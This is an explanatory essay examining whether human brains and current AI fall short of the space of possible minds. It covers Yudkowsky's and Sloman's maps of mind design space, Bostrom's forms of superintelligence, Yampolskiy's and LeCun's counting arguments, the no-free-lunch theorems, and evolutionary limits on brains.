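# How far brains and current AI fall short of the space of possible minds

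## Minds, designs and three senses of falling short

Many writers on artificial intelligence hold that the human mind is one design among very many possible ones. On their view, evolution on Earth happened to produce a few kinds of mind, and other kinds, some far more capable, could exist even though no animal has come near them. Some sceptics think the human mind can already grasp anything that any mind could. Others expect all capable minds to resemble one another, or doubt that a more capable mind would achieve much more or that anyone could build one.

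The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a writer on the risks of AI, in a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked readers to imagine a map of "mind design space". A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, and a larger but still tiny circle around it holds all biological life. The rest of the map holds "minds-in-general". The whole map sits within an even larger space of optimisation processes, which are processes that steer towards some outcomes rather than others, with or without thought. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the map, because it produces complex machinery mindlessly.

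The reason for drawing humans so close together comes from genetics. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them independently, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so selection has almost nothing to favour. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly everyone has nearly all the parts. Brains are complicated machinery, so people should share a brain design and differ in the details. This is a decent argument for a small human circle, but it doesn't establish the size of the rest of the map, which has no scale.

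Yudkowsky drew the map differently in a June 2008 post, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. There the human dot sits inside an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which might be much smarter than humans but would still be people in some sense. The ellipse sits inside a volume of "posthuman" minds, meaning whatever a transhuman might grow up into, and minds-in-general fill the rest. The chapter's earlier map sorts minds by kind and was meant to stop readers from predicting an AI's behavior by imagining themselves in its place. The post's map also includes minds that are better than human ones, so someone could accept the chapter's map but doubt this one.

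The idea is older than either drawing. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist, proposed a "rational psychology" in papers going back to 1983, and in *The Foundations of Psychology* described its subject as all possible ways of organising a mind. The phrase most people now use comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that Sloman wanted researchers from several disciplines to describe that structure together, by surveying what different systems can do and then asking which internal mechanisms explain the differences. Sloman thought the space has many discontinuities, so it is a mistake to look for one line between things with minds and things without, or to imagine a smooth gradation from one to the other. For instance, a program that can call itself as a subroutine differs in kind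 from one that can't, and there is no halfway version. If he is right, a flat map is a little misleading, because "near" and "far" may not mean much on it. In later work Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements, and argued that no single architecture is the right one, because each does well in some niches and worse in others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to ability in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth, a collection of quotations), and that they fill that role because they got there first. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, returned to Sloman's wider interest in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018). His space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could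 have evolved but never did, extraterrestrial minds, and every form of AI that people might build. In June, AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, announced a talk that proposed to map the properties of mind "without prioritizing the human".

### What counts as a mind

In this debate, a mind can be any system that takes in information, builds some model of its surroundings and chooses what to do. This is close to what Shanahan calls an agent, which has sensory input, some form of action, and a part in between that decides. A crow qualifies, and so does a program that reads a bug report and repairs the code. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has no model of anything, and natural selection doesn't either. The definition doesn't require consciousness. Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds, which makes sense only if a system can belong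 to that space without being conscious.

A mind's cognitive architecture is its fixed organisation: its parts, its memory, the connections between them and the rule by which it learns. It doesn't include what the mind has learned. A Finnish speaker and a Japanese speaker know different things but, as far as anyone can tell, have the same architecture. In this sense, all humans could fit in a dot. Yampolskiy instead treats every mind as a piece of software, so two people with different memories plausibly count as two different minds. This greatly increases the number of minds without adding any new architectures.

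The space of possible minds is then the set of all designs that would count as minds. That leaves the word "possible", and writers use it for at least four different sets:

- **Logically possible minds.** Any design without a contradiction in it belongs here. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an example. It needs unlimited computation, so no physical machine could be one. Yudkowsky doubts that people would recognise AIXI as a mind, though it takes in observations, models where they come from and picks actions, which is enough.
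- **Physically possible minds.** These obey the laws of nature, whether or not anything could ever bring them about. A computer with the mass of a moon might be one.
- **Minds that evolution could reach.** Here every ancestor along the way has to survive and breed with the design as it stands at that point. Shanahan's essay *Conscious exotica*, which RealClearBooks carried in 2020, includes life-forms that could have evolved on Earth under other conditions.
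- **Minds that engineers could build.** This set depends on the date. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that a superintelligence is out of reach for present-day chips because it would need more energy than civilisation can supply, and adds that nothing rules one out in principle. Whether or not the estimate holds up, it places such a mind among the physically possible ones and outside the buildable ones.

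Every physically possible mind is logically possible, and the minds evolution can produce and the minds engineers can build are all physically possible. But neither of these last two sets contains the other. Nobody can yet build a crow's brain, and it's hard to think of a line of animals that could have evolved into a system that learned only from text.

Much confusion comes from mixing up these sets. According to the 2008 post, the space contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine". This is a claim about logical possibility, but the lesson readers usually draw from it is about the AI systems that companies will actually make. Those come from a much smaller set, which might be considerably more uniform. *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement of the argument on Arbital, allows for this. It grants that one can still ask what most mind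 designs have in common, and suggests only that an unusual design without the common property may exist somewhere.

### Variety, ability and efficiency

"Falling short" can also mean three different things, each of which can be true without the others. Brains could fall short in variety, because most kinds of possible mind don't exist on Earth. They could fall short in ability, because better minds could exist. Or they could fall short in efficiency, because some other system could do the same thinking with less energy, material or learning time.

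The size and variety of the space of minds don't establish whether any possible mind is smarter than a person. Suppose the space contained human brains and a billion other architectures, each with its own senses, way of storing memories and goals, but none of the others could solve a problem that a mouse can't. Human brains would be a tiny part of that space but the most capable minds in it.

A mind can also gain ability without changing its design. If a computer ran a neuron-by-neuron copy of a human brain a thousand times faster than the original, the copy would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. For most practical purposes, it would be far more capable than the person it came from, but it would have the same architecture, so it would sit very close to the human dot on Yudkowsky's map.

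Efficiency can vary independently of both. A brain that had exactly the thoughts of a normal one on a tenth of the power would be more efficient but no cleverer. A machine can also beat people at a task while wasting energy at a rate no animal could sustain. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's consumption at less than a millionth of that of the largest supercomputer. The comparison is rough, since a supercomputer runs many jobs and isn't a single mind, but it shows why someone might think brains are poor in ability but very efficient.

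Inferring one of these from another requires a further premise. More variety makes a better mind more likely if ability differs a lot between designs and evolution tried only a few of them. Better efficiency allows more ability if an animal can use the energy it saves to run extra neurons, and if extra neurons help. *Beyond scaling* (2026) compares how brains handle long-distance wiring, which grows faster than the brain itself. Different groups of animals seem to have dealt with this problem differently. Rodent brains mostly avoid it by staying small, primate brains connect a smaller fraction of their neurons over long distances as they grow, and birds use another layout. These differences are evidence of some variety in architecture, all in response to a problem of efficiency, but the comparison doesn't yet show which animals have more ability.

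### Faster, more numerous, better

We need to distinguish between kinds of ability, and most people use Bostrom's division. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to his book, explains it with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The standard example is a copied brain. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects such minds because electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could exchange signals about two million times faster.

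The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects working together that, as a whole, vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A thousand copies of one skilled programmer, each taking a piece of a project and sharing what it learns, would be a step in that direction. The gain depends on the task. Grace points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

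The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee can't follow a proof in geometry, and more time or more chimpanzees probably wouldn't help much. Another kind of mind might surpass ours in the same way that ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

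Bostrom adds that the three forms have different "direct reach", meaning that they are good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. A fast enough team of human-like minds could design a mind of higher quality and give it the problems they couldn't solve themselves. So fast minds may eventually be able to solve any problem that a higher-quality mind can, though not always in a practical amount of time.

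Not everyone thinks speed belongs on the list. Yorick Wilks (2019), an AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College in London, argued that recognising patterns takes a large memory with good indexing and retrieval, and that anyone can get raw speed by running enough processors in parallel. On this view, it is hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence. This seems right about insight but less right about output, because a system that could do a year's research in a morning would have an advantage over slower rivals even if the research was of ordinary quality.

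Only one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, quality, clearly requires a design unlike the human one. People could in principle achieve the other two, speed and collective superintelligence, by running human minds faster or in greater numbers. An argument that brains fall far short of the best possible minds may therefore depend much less on non-human designs than the picture of a space of possible minds suggests.

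### The brain in numbers

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that a sample of four only places the male average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study Goriely could find used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, but weight and neuron count showed no clear relation among those five brains. The data support only a rough range of 60 to 100 billion.

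About 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives that figure and a total of roughly 100 trillion dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive many of their connections, or synapses. That is about 6,000 spines per cortical neuron, and a single large cell can form about 30,000 synapses. Such totals are estimates. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halve the result because every synapse joins two cells.

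More neurons don't automatically mean more ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, though some estimates are nearer 12. Its signals are slow compared with those in electronics. Researchers have measured speeds of up to 27 metres per second in the cortical fibres of monkeys, and *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* calculates that a signal would need to travel at about 30 metres per second to cross 15 centimetres of human brain in 5 milliseconds. Few connections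 are likely to be that fast. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, stimulated and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 17 people and found mostly slow connections and a few fast ones. Waves of activity that spread along the cortex are slower still, typically 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second, according to *Macroscale traveling waves evoked by single-pulse stimulation of the human brain*.

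The other minds open to study are current AI systems. Most start as a large network of simple numerical units whose connection strengths, or weights, are random. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes how engineers give the network huge amounts of text with words missing, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network guesses those words well. The engineers then set it tasks such as mathematics and programming and strengthen whatever led to good results. This history is unlike any animal's, which is why the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treats language models as a separate kind of mind.

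## Counting possible minds: how small is the human share?

Yudkowsky's map of minds has no scale, so it can't show whether humans fill a thousandth of the space or a trillionth. To estimate the share, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, counted possible minds, and Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, counted the tasks a mind might face. Both found that the human share is effectively zero. Their arithmetic is fine, but it supports much weaker conclusions than it seems to.

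### Minds as numbers

Yampolskiy starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. If that is right, an accurate enough simulation of a person would be a mind, so a program can be a mind. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which is also a whole number written in binary. Every mind therefore has its own number, although many numbers don't encode a mind. This makes the set of minds countable, which means one could in principle list them all, even if the list never ended.

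To prove that there are infinitely many possible minds, Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N and a copy whose favourite number is N+1. He holds that a single different fact makes a different mind, so the copy counts as a new one, and the same step works for N+2, N+3 and so on. Another proof shows that there are also infinitely many designs. One version of a program could wait one nanosecond after every step, the next version two nanoseconds, the next three, and so on. Each version is a different program and so a different design, even if they all solve problems in the same way.

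About 100 billion people have ever lived. Any finite number is negligible next to an infinite set, and Yampolskiy concludes that human minds are "only a small constant size subset" of possible minds. He says the same of dogs, bugs and animals in general.

The proofs are valid, but they rely on counting two minds as different even when they barely differ. A woman who changed her favourite number would count as a new mind. The same method would prove that there are infinitely many bread recipes, by adding one more grain of salt each time, but it wouldn't show how many kinds of bread there are or how good bread can get.

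The comparison is also lopsided because it sets actual people against possible minds. A possible person can have any favourite number too. If minds can have unlimited memory, there are infinitely many possible human-like minds as well. If they can't, because no physical brain can store an arbitrarily long number, no other physical mind can store one either, and the proof fails for all physical minds. Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He says that no largest mind exists, but that if minds need some physical form, the largest might be one at the physical limits of computation. So his claim that there are infinitely many minds applies to logically possible minds and may not apply to physically possible ones.

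### Shares of an endless list

To call something "a tiny part" of a space, or to say what "most" of the space is like, we need a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to parts of the space. For a finite set, we can count the members. We can't give every item on an endless list the same probability, because the probabilities have to add up to one. If each item gets zero, the total is zero, and if each gets the same amount above zero, the total is infinite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, note that this problem is common, and that uniform distributions over general spaces are ill-defined or don't exist.

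One way around this is to calculate the share among the first items on the list and see what value it approaches as we include more. Among the whole numbers in their usual order, the share of even numbers approaches a half. If we instead write two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches a third. Programs have no usual order, since the number that encodes a program depends on the programming language. So if there are infinitely many human-like minds, their share could be almost anything, depending on the order we choose.

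Any finite set has a share of zero in an infinite list, however the list is ordered, so Yampolskiy is right about the 100 billion actual humans. But if a future civilisation built a trillion superintelligences, each with its own design, their share would also be zero.

Measuring any group's share of possible minds also requires deciding which programs are minds. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide nontrivial facts about what an arbitrary program does. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding this problem by setting an arbitrary time limit on the test. He leaves the distribution of minds over the space as an open problem for a new field he calls "intellectology". One option is to give shorter programs more weight, but nothing in the list of programs requires that choice.

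In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) treat the space of minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms. They observe that human minds can perform only a limited number of these and conclude that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds". They add that Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox described this in 2012 as another Copernican revolution, which removes human minds from the centre.

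The conclusion doesn't follow. "Majority" needs a measure, and they don't give one. Even with a measure, an algorithm that no human can perform could be useless. The best argument for the inference is probably about size. If we list programs from shortest to longest, all but finitely many are too long to fit in a human brain, so if longer programs were smarter, most minds would be smarter than people. But longer programs aren't necessarily smarter, since a program can be lengthened with instructions that do nothing.

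Yampolskiy's own proof with the delays suggests the opposite. Every brilliant mind on the list has a version that waits a nanosecond after each step, a version that waits a year, and an endless series of still slower ones. All but finitely many of these versions think more slowly than any person, so if we counted minds this way, most versions of even the best mind would be useless in practice.

### A million nerve fibres

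LeCun's argument does not use infinite sets. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. He said that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many we can't (quoted in Fast Company, 2025). He mentioned mathematical arguments for this, and later that month he set one out in a public reply to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

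Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from whether it is hot, brightly coloured or reeking. These three yes-or-no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A prediction rule assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each kind, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each extra feature doubles the number of kinds, which squares the number of rules. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of bowl and 2^1,024 rules, a number with 309 digits.

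A device that needs B bits to describe in full has one of 2^B possible descriptions. Each description specifies one device, and each device follows one rule, so devices of that size can follow at most 2^B different rules between them. With B = 1,000, that is at most 2^1,000 of the 2^1,024 rules for ten features, or about one in 17 million.

LeCun applies this to vision. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and for simplicity he treats each as either on or off. That gives 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, or about 10^301,030. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a face is in view, assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. He assumes the brain has 10^14 synapses and allows 32 bits to describe each one, for a total of 3.2 × 10^15 bits. A brain can therefore realise at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions. The exponent in that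 number has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of possible tasks has more than 300,000.

The argument fails without the double exponent. In an earlier interview with Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns, and it is far below the brain's ceiling.

The figures for the brain are rough, but this barely affects the conclusion. For example, 32 bits might describe the strength of a synapse but not which neuron it leads to. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 more bits, which roughly doubles the total. A device can cover every possible function of a task's yes-or-no inputs only if it has at least one bit for each input pattern. Each added input doubles the number of patterns, so doubling the device's bits raises the limit by only one input.

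| Device | Bits | Most inputs for which it could cover every function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| A machine a million times larger | 3.2 × 10^21 | 71 |
| One bit for every atom in the observable universe | about 10^80 | 265 |

The million fibres aren't necessary for the argument, since a brain already fails at 52 inputs. But a machine a million times larger fails at 72, and a computer made from every atom in the observable universe would fail long before a million inputs. By this count, every brain or machine that physics allows is extremely specialised, so the argument can't show that machines better than the brain are possible.

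The ceiling also applies to any mind of that size, whatever its architecture. The number 2^(3.2 × 10^15) covers every possible setting of those bits, and nearly all of the settings would describe something quite unlike a person. So the count isn't a comparison between the human design and other designs.

### What the missing functions are like

Nearly all the functions that brains miss are patternless, so missing them is less worrying than missing useful ones would be. The standard way to make "patternless" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. If a string has a pattern, a program much shorter than the string can produce it; otherwise, the shortest program more or less has to contain the string.

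Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, restate the known result that, among all strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a description at least k bits shorter than the string. A rule that gives a yes-or-no verdict for every combination of ten yes-or-no features is a table of 1,024 verdicts, one bit each. At most about one such table in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the table. The rest have essentially no pattern to understand, so the only way to get their verdicts right is to look them up.

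Tasks that people care about aren't like this. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real datasets and used the trained networks to compress the correct answers. On most of the datasets, the compressed answers took up far less space than a plain list. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, arranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks did well enough for mathematical guarantees on their accuracy to hold, although the data had no spatial layout. Quite different real problems seem to share some structure, and a learner that prefers simple patterns can use it in many fields.

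LeCun doesn't think we can dismiss the missing functions so easily. In his interview with Fridman, he compares them to heat. We describe a gas by its pressure, temperature and volume, and we call everything else about its molecules entropy. He suggests that the molecules' motion may have strong structure that we are not wired to perceive. This is possible and would matter if true. But it is a claim about functions that have a short description, and those are a negligible part of his count. Finding such structure would be evidence that human minds miss things, but that evidence would not depend on the number of possible functions.

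In his better argument, from the same interview, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and putting in a device that shuffles the million fibres in a fixed but random way. All the information would still reach the brain. But LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart.

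Nobody has done this, so the result is a prediction. But unlike the count, it concerns a task with a lot of structure. About 20 million bits are enough to describe the shuffle, a tiny amount next to 3.2 × 10^15. Another design would also do better at this task. An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit in the next layer doesn't take into account which inputs are neighbours, so it would learn from the shuffled pictures exactly as well as from normal ones. The brain is wired as if nearby points belong together. That is true of nearly everything an animal needs to see, and a mind without such wiring would probably need far more examples to learn to see normally.

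### When every task counts equally

LeCun's count gives every function the same weight, so the rule for recognising a face counts once, as does each patternless table. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out a strange consequence of this weighting.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) covers algorithms that search for the best of many options, such as the lowest point in a landscape. It proves that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on the remaining problems, by an amount that cancels the gain. In symbols, the sum over all possible landscapes, Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A), is the same for every algorithm A, where f is the landscape, m is the number of points the algorithm has tried so far, and Φ is its score. For example, when the goal is to find a low point, an algorithm that goes downhill does no better, averaged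 over all landscapes, than one that goes uphill (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

This sounds absurd because real landscapes are mostly smooth. But if every landscape is equally likely, most are random noise. The height of one point then doesn't help predict the height of the next, so it makes no difference where the algorithm looks.

The same thing happens with learning. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds of oats and has to predict the other two. There are four ways these could turn out. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one case, one is right in two cases, and neither is right in the last. The average error is therefore one half, even for a learner that always predicts the opposite of what its experience suggests.

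If we give all possible tasks equal weight, human brains cover almost none of them, but a person, a superintelligence and a coin would all learn equally well on average. So someone who uses equal weights to show that the human share is tiny can't also use them to argue that much better minds exist.

There is little reason to accept equal weights anyway. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that they amount to assuming that learning is impossible, since experience would never improve the next guess. Wolpert says that he uses a uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and that the theorems are not an argument for it. On his account, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it actually meets. But he also thinks that people who reject equal weights still have to defend a particular alternative, and that if we average over all possible distributions,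 the algorithms tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this averaging repeats the unjustified assumption one level up. They seem to be right, because weighting all distributions equally is no more reasonable than weighting all tasks equally.

The exact tie also holds only for certain sets of problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, algorithms tie only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the heights of any landscape in the set among its points always produces a landscape that is also in the set. A set of smooth hills fails this test, because shuffling the heights turns hills into noise. Igel and Toussaint say that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

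A weaker theorem doesn't need equal weights. It shows that for any fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data, there is some situation in which that rule does badly and another does well. If human brains work by such a rule, some other design beats them at something. The same limit applies to any machine that might replace them, and the theorem doesn't show whether the tasks on which brains lose are worth doing.

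### General or universal

Hassabis had objected to LeCun's podcast remarks before LeCun posted his count. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean something less demanding, an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

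They also argued about chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because we don't have the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

In reply, LeCun granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation. But he said that the person would be so inefficient at most problems that this ability would be of little use when time and memory are limited, as in chess.

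A lot depends on what "enough" means in Hassabis's definition. To learn a patternless function of a million inputs, a mind would have to see nearly all of the 10^301,030 patterns. Someone who saw ten new images every second for 80 years would see about 25 billion. So universality is no help with the functions in LeCun's count, though no one has any reason to want to learn them. Chess is a more useful example, because it has plenty of structure and ordinary computers play it far better than people do. Two machines can both be universal in Turing's sense while one of them takes a billion times as long as the other. If the question is whether brains fall short of other possible minds in practice, LeCun is right to ask about efficiency, and Hassabis's point about Turing machines doesn't answer him. (Whether universality would let people *understand* anything is a separate dispute.)

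Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people. He isn't good compared with the best computers, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than we can. In reply to Hassabis, they say that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they don't consider obvious, finite memory, time and attention leave us with "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

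They want the field to replace "artificial general intelligence" as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system picks up new skills rather than by how many it already has. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, with separate AIs for tasks such as protein folding and doing laundry.

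The no-free-lunch theorem, one of the reasons Goldfeder and colleagues give for favouring specialists over generalists, doesn't really support their case. If all tasks count equally, specialists and generalists do equally well on average. If some tasks count more than others, the result depends on how much those tasks have in common. Goldblum and colleagues argue that tasks have a lot in common, because a few general designs have replaced many specialised ones over the history of machine learning. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument from limited resources. A system that uses some of its capacity for laundry has less left for proteins, and training a network on several tasks at once sometimes makes it worse at each, though experiments would have to show how often.

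Their definition also drops the equal weighting behind LeCun's count. It includes tasks outside the human range only if they "have utility", a condition they added to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. Those would include nearly all of the functions that the brain was missing. They don't define utility, but they mention economic value and the agreement of society as options. They say the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it greatly affects the size of the human share. If utility means present economic value, people can probably learn most useful tasks, because the economy grew up around what people can do. If it includes whatever would be valuable to some other kind of mind, the share could be much smaller, and nobody has a list of those tasks to count.

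## What evolution could not reach: the case that brains are contingent

Since counting designs can't show that better minds exist, the case for them rests mostly on the history of brains. Its central claim is that brains are contingent. They are the way they are because of how evolution happened to go, and neither physics nor logic required it. Different writers have defended different parts of this case, but it comes down to four premises:

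1. Natural selection alters inherited parts in small steps, and each step has to pay off in surviving offspring. A population can therefore get stuck with a design that is worse than others it can't reach.
2. Brains evolved under limits that a designer need not accept, such as scarce food, a narrow birth canal, slow signals and the dangers of a long childhood.
3. Humans are a recent species, and they started a civilisation about as soon as any species could. They are probably close to the least intelligent species able to do so.
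4. People have nearly the same brains but differ greatly in ability, so small changes to a brain can have large effects.

If all four premises are true, minds far more capable than ours could probably exist. But the premises vary a lot in strength, and some support weaker conclusions than people usually draw from them.

### Small steps that each have to pay

The human appendix is a simple example of how selection gets stuck. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, point out that appendicitis often strikes the young and can kill them without surgery, so our ancestors would probably have done better with no appendix at all. But a small appendix is more prone to appendicitis than a large one, so selection would have acted against any lineage whose appendix began to shrink. Because selection can't remove the organ in one step, the present appendix may be a local optimum, a design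 that every small change makes worse even though losing it entirely would probably be better.

Genes that affect several traits can cause a similar problem. A variant called ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age, but it also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. Keeping the benefits without the harm would take further mutations that cancel the harmful effect and leave the others alone. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that evolution usually resolves such conflicts, given enough time.

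A helpful mutation can take a very long time to spread. If one in 10,000 copies of a gene carries a new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1 per cent, the mutation needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to reach half the population. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it needs only 92 generations. Real advantages seem to lie in between. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. It found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly changed how common a variant was, with a typical advantage of about 0.86 per cent per generation. With that advantage, the same spread takes roughly 27,000 years.

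Evolution cannot produce some designs, however long selection runs. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into continuous metal. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that any organism could have evolved a fast silicon chip to help its neurons.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that real dead ends may be rare. A population is at a local optimum only if every available change makes things worse, and a brain depends on thousands of genes, so there are many possible changes. Dead ends may be particularly rare for traits that vary smoothly, such as the size of the cortex. Local optima are more plausible where a half-finished change is useless. For example, an animal with a few stretches of metal wire in its nerves, and no way to pass signals into or out of them, would be worse off than one with none. So the premise is strong for changes of architecture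 and fairly weak for adjustments to an existing one. It also concerns designs that would leave more offspring, which needn't be better at thinking.

### Food, birth and a long childhood

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Together with the heart, gut, liver and kidneys, it accounts for 70 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. The brain's 20 watts come to about 400 kilocalories a day, so a person whose brain used twice as much power would need to eat roughly one more large sandwich a day. Most people in rich countries could do this easily, but a forager in a bad season could starve. Other animals seem to face the same trade-off between brain size and energy. Bats that hunt in open spaces, where catching food takes a lot of energy but not much thought, have relatively small brains.

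A large brain is most burdensome early in life. Bostrom and Sandberg report that the brain uses 60 per cent of a newborn's energy, which the mother has to supply. The baby's head also has to fit through a birth canal that can't widen much without making it harder for the mother to walk upright. A baby could in principle be born with a smaller brain and finish growing it later, but it would then be helpless for longer, which was far more dangerous on the savannah than it is now.

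A machine has none of these problems. It can draw power from the grid, it can fill a building, and it doesn't need a parent to carry it around. Its signals can also travel far faster than the brain's. (Physics sets limits of its own, but these are a separate matter.)

This is probably the best supported of the four premises, but removing a limit helps only if it was holding ability back. Among people, the correlation between brain size and scores on cognitive tests is about 0.33 in Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter and about 0.4 in its 2021 update, so size accounts for only 11 to 16 per cent of the variation. The elephant's 257 billion neurons are another reason not to assume that bigger is better. Some of the limits may also have been useful, as with a long childhood, which is dangerous but gives a child years to learn.

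### The first civilisation

Bostrom suggests, based on timing, that humans are probably the stupidest species able to start a technological civilisation. If our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly over millions of years, and a civilisation begins soon after some species becomes smart enough to start one, then the first species to do so will be only just smart enough, because it won't have had time to evolve much further. In the passage on organism.earth, Bostrom adds that we are not "in any sense optimally adapted" to this role.

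The weak point is the assumption that a lack of intelligence delayed civilisation. An online essay, *How minimal is our intelligence?*, argues that climate and diet delayed it instead. A city needs food that people can grow in bulk and store for years, which in practice means grain. The Fertile Crescent had an unusually wide choice of wild grains and, once the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago, a stable climate in which to grow them. An earlier warm period, from 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, produced no civilisation. The essay's explanation is that people then relied on fish from African lakes and rivers for a fatty acid that growing brains need. They did not evolve a gene that let them make it from other foods, and so settle in drier places, until about 80,000 years ago. This explanation relies heavily on a single gene and would be hard to check.

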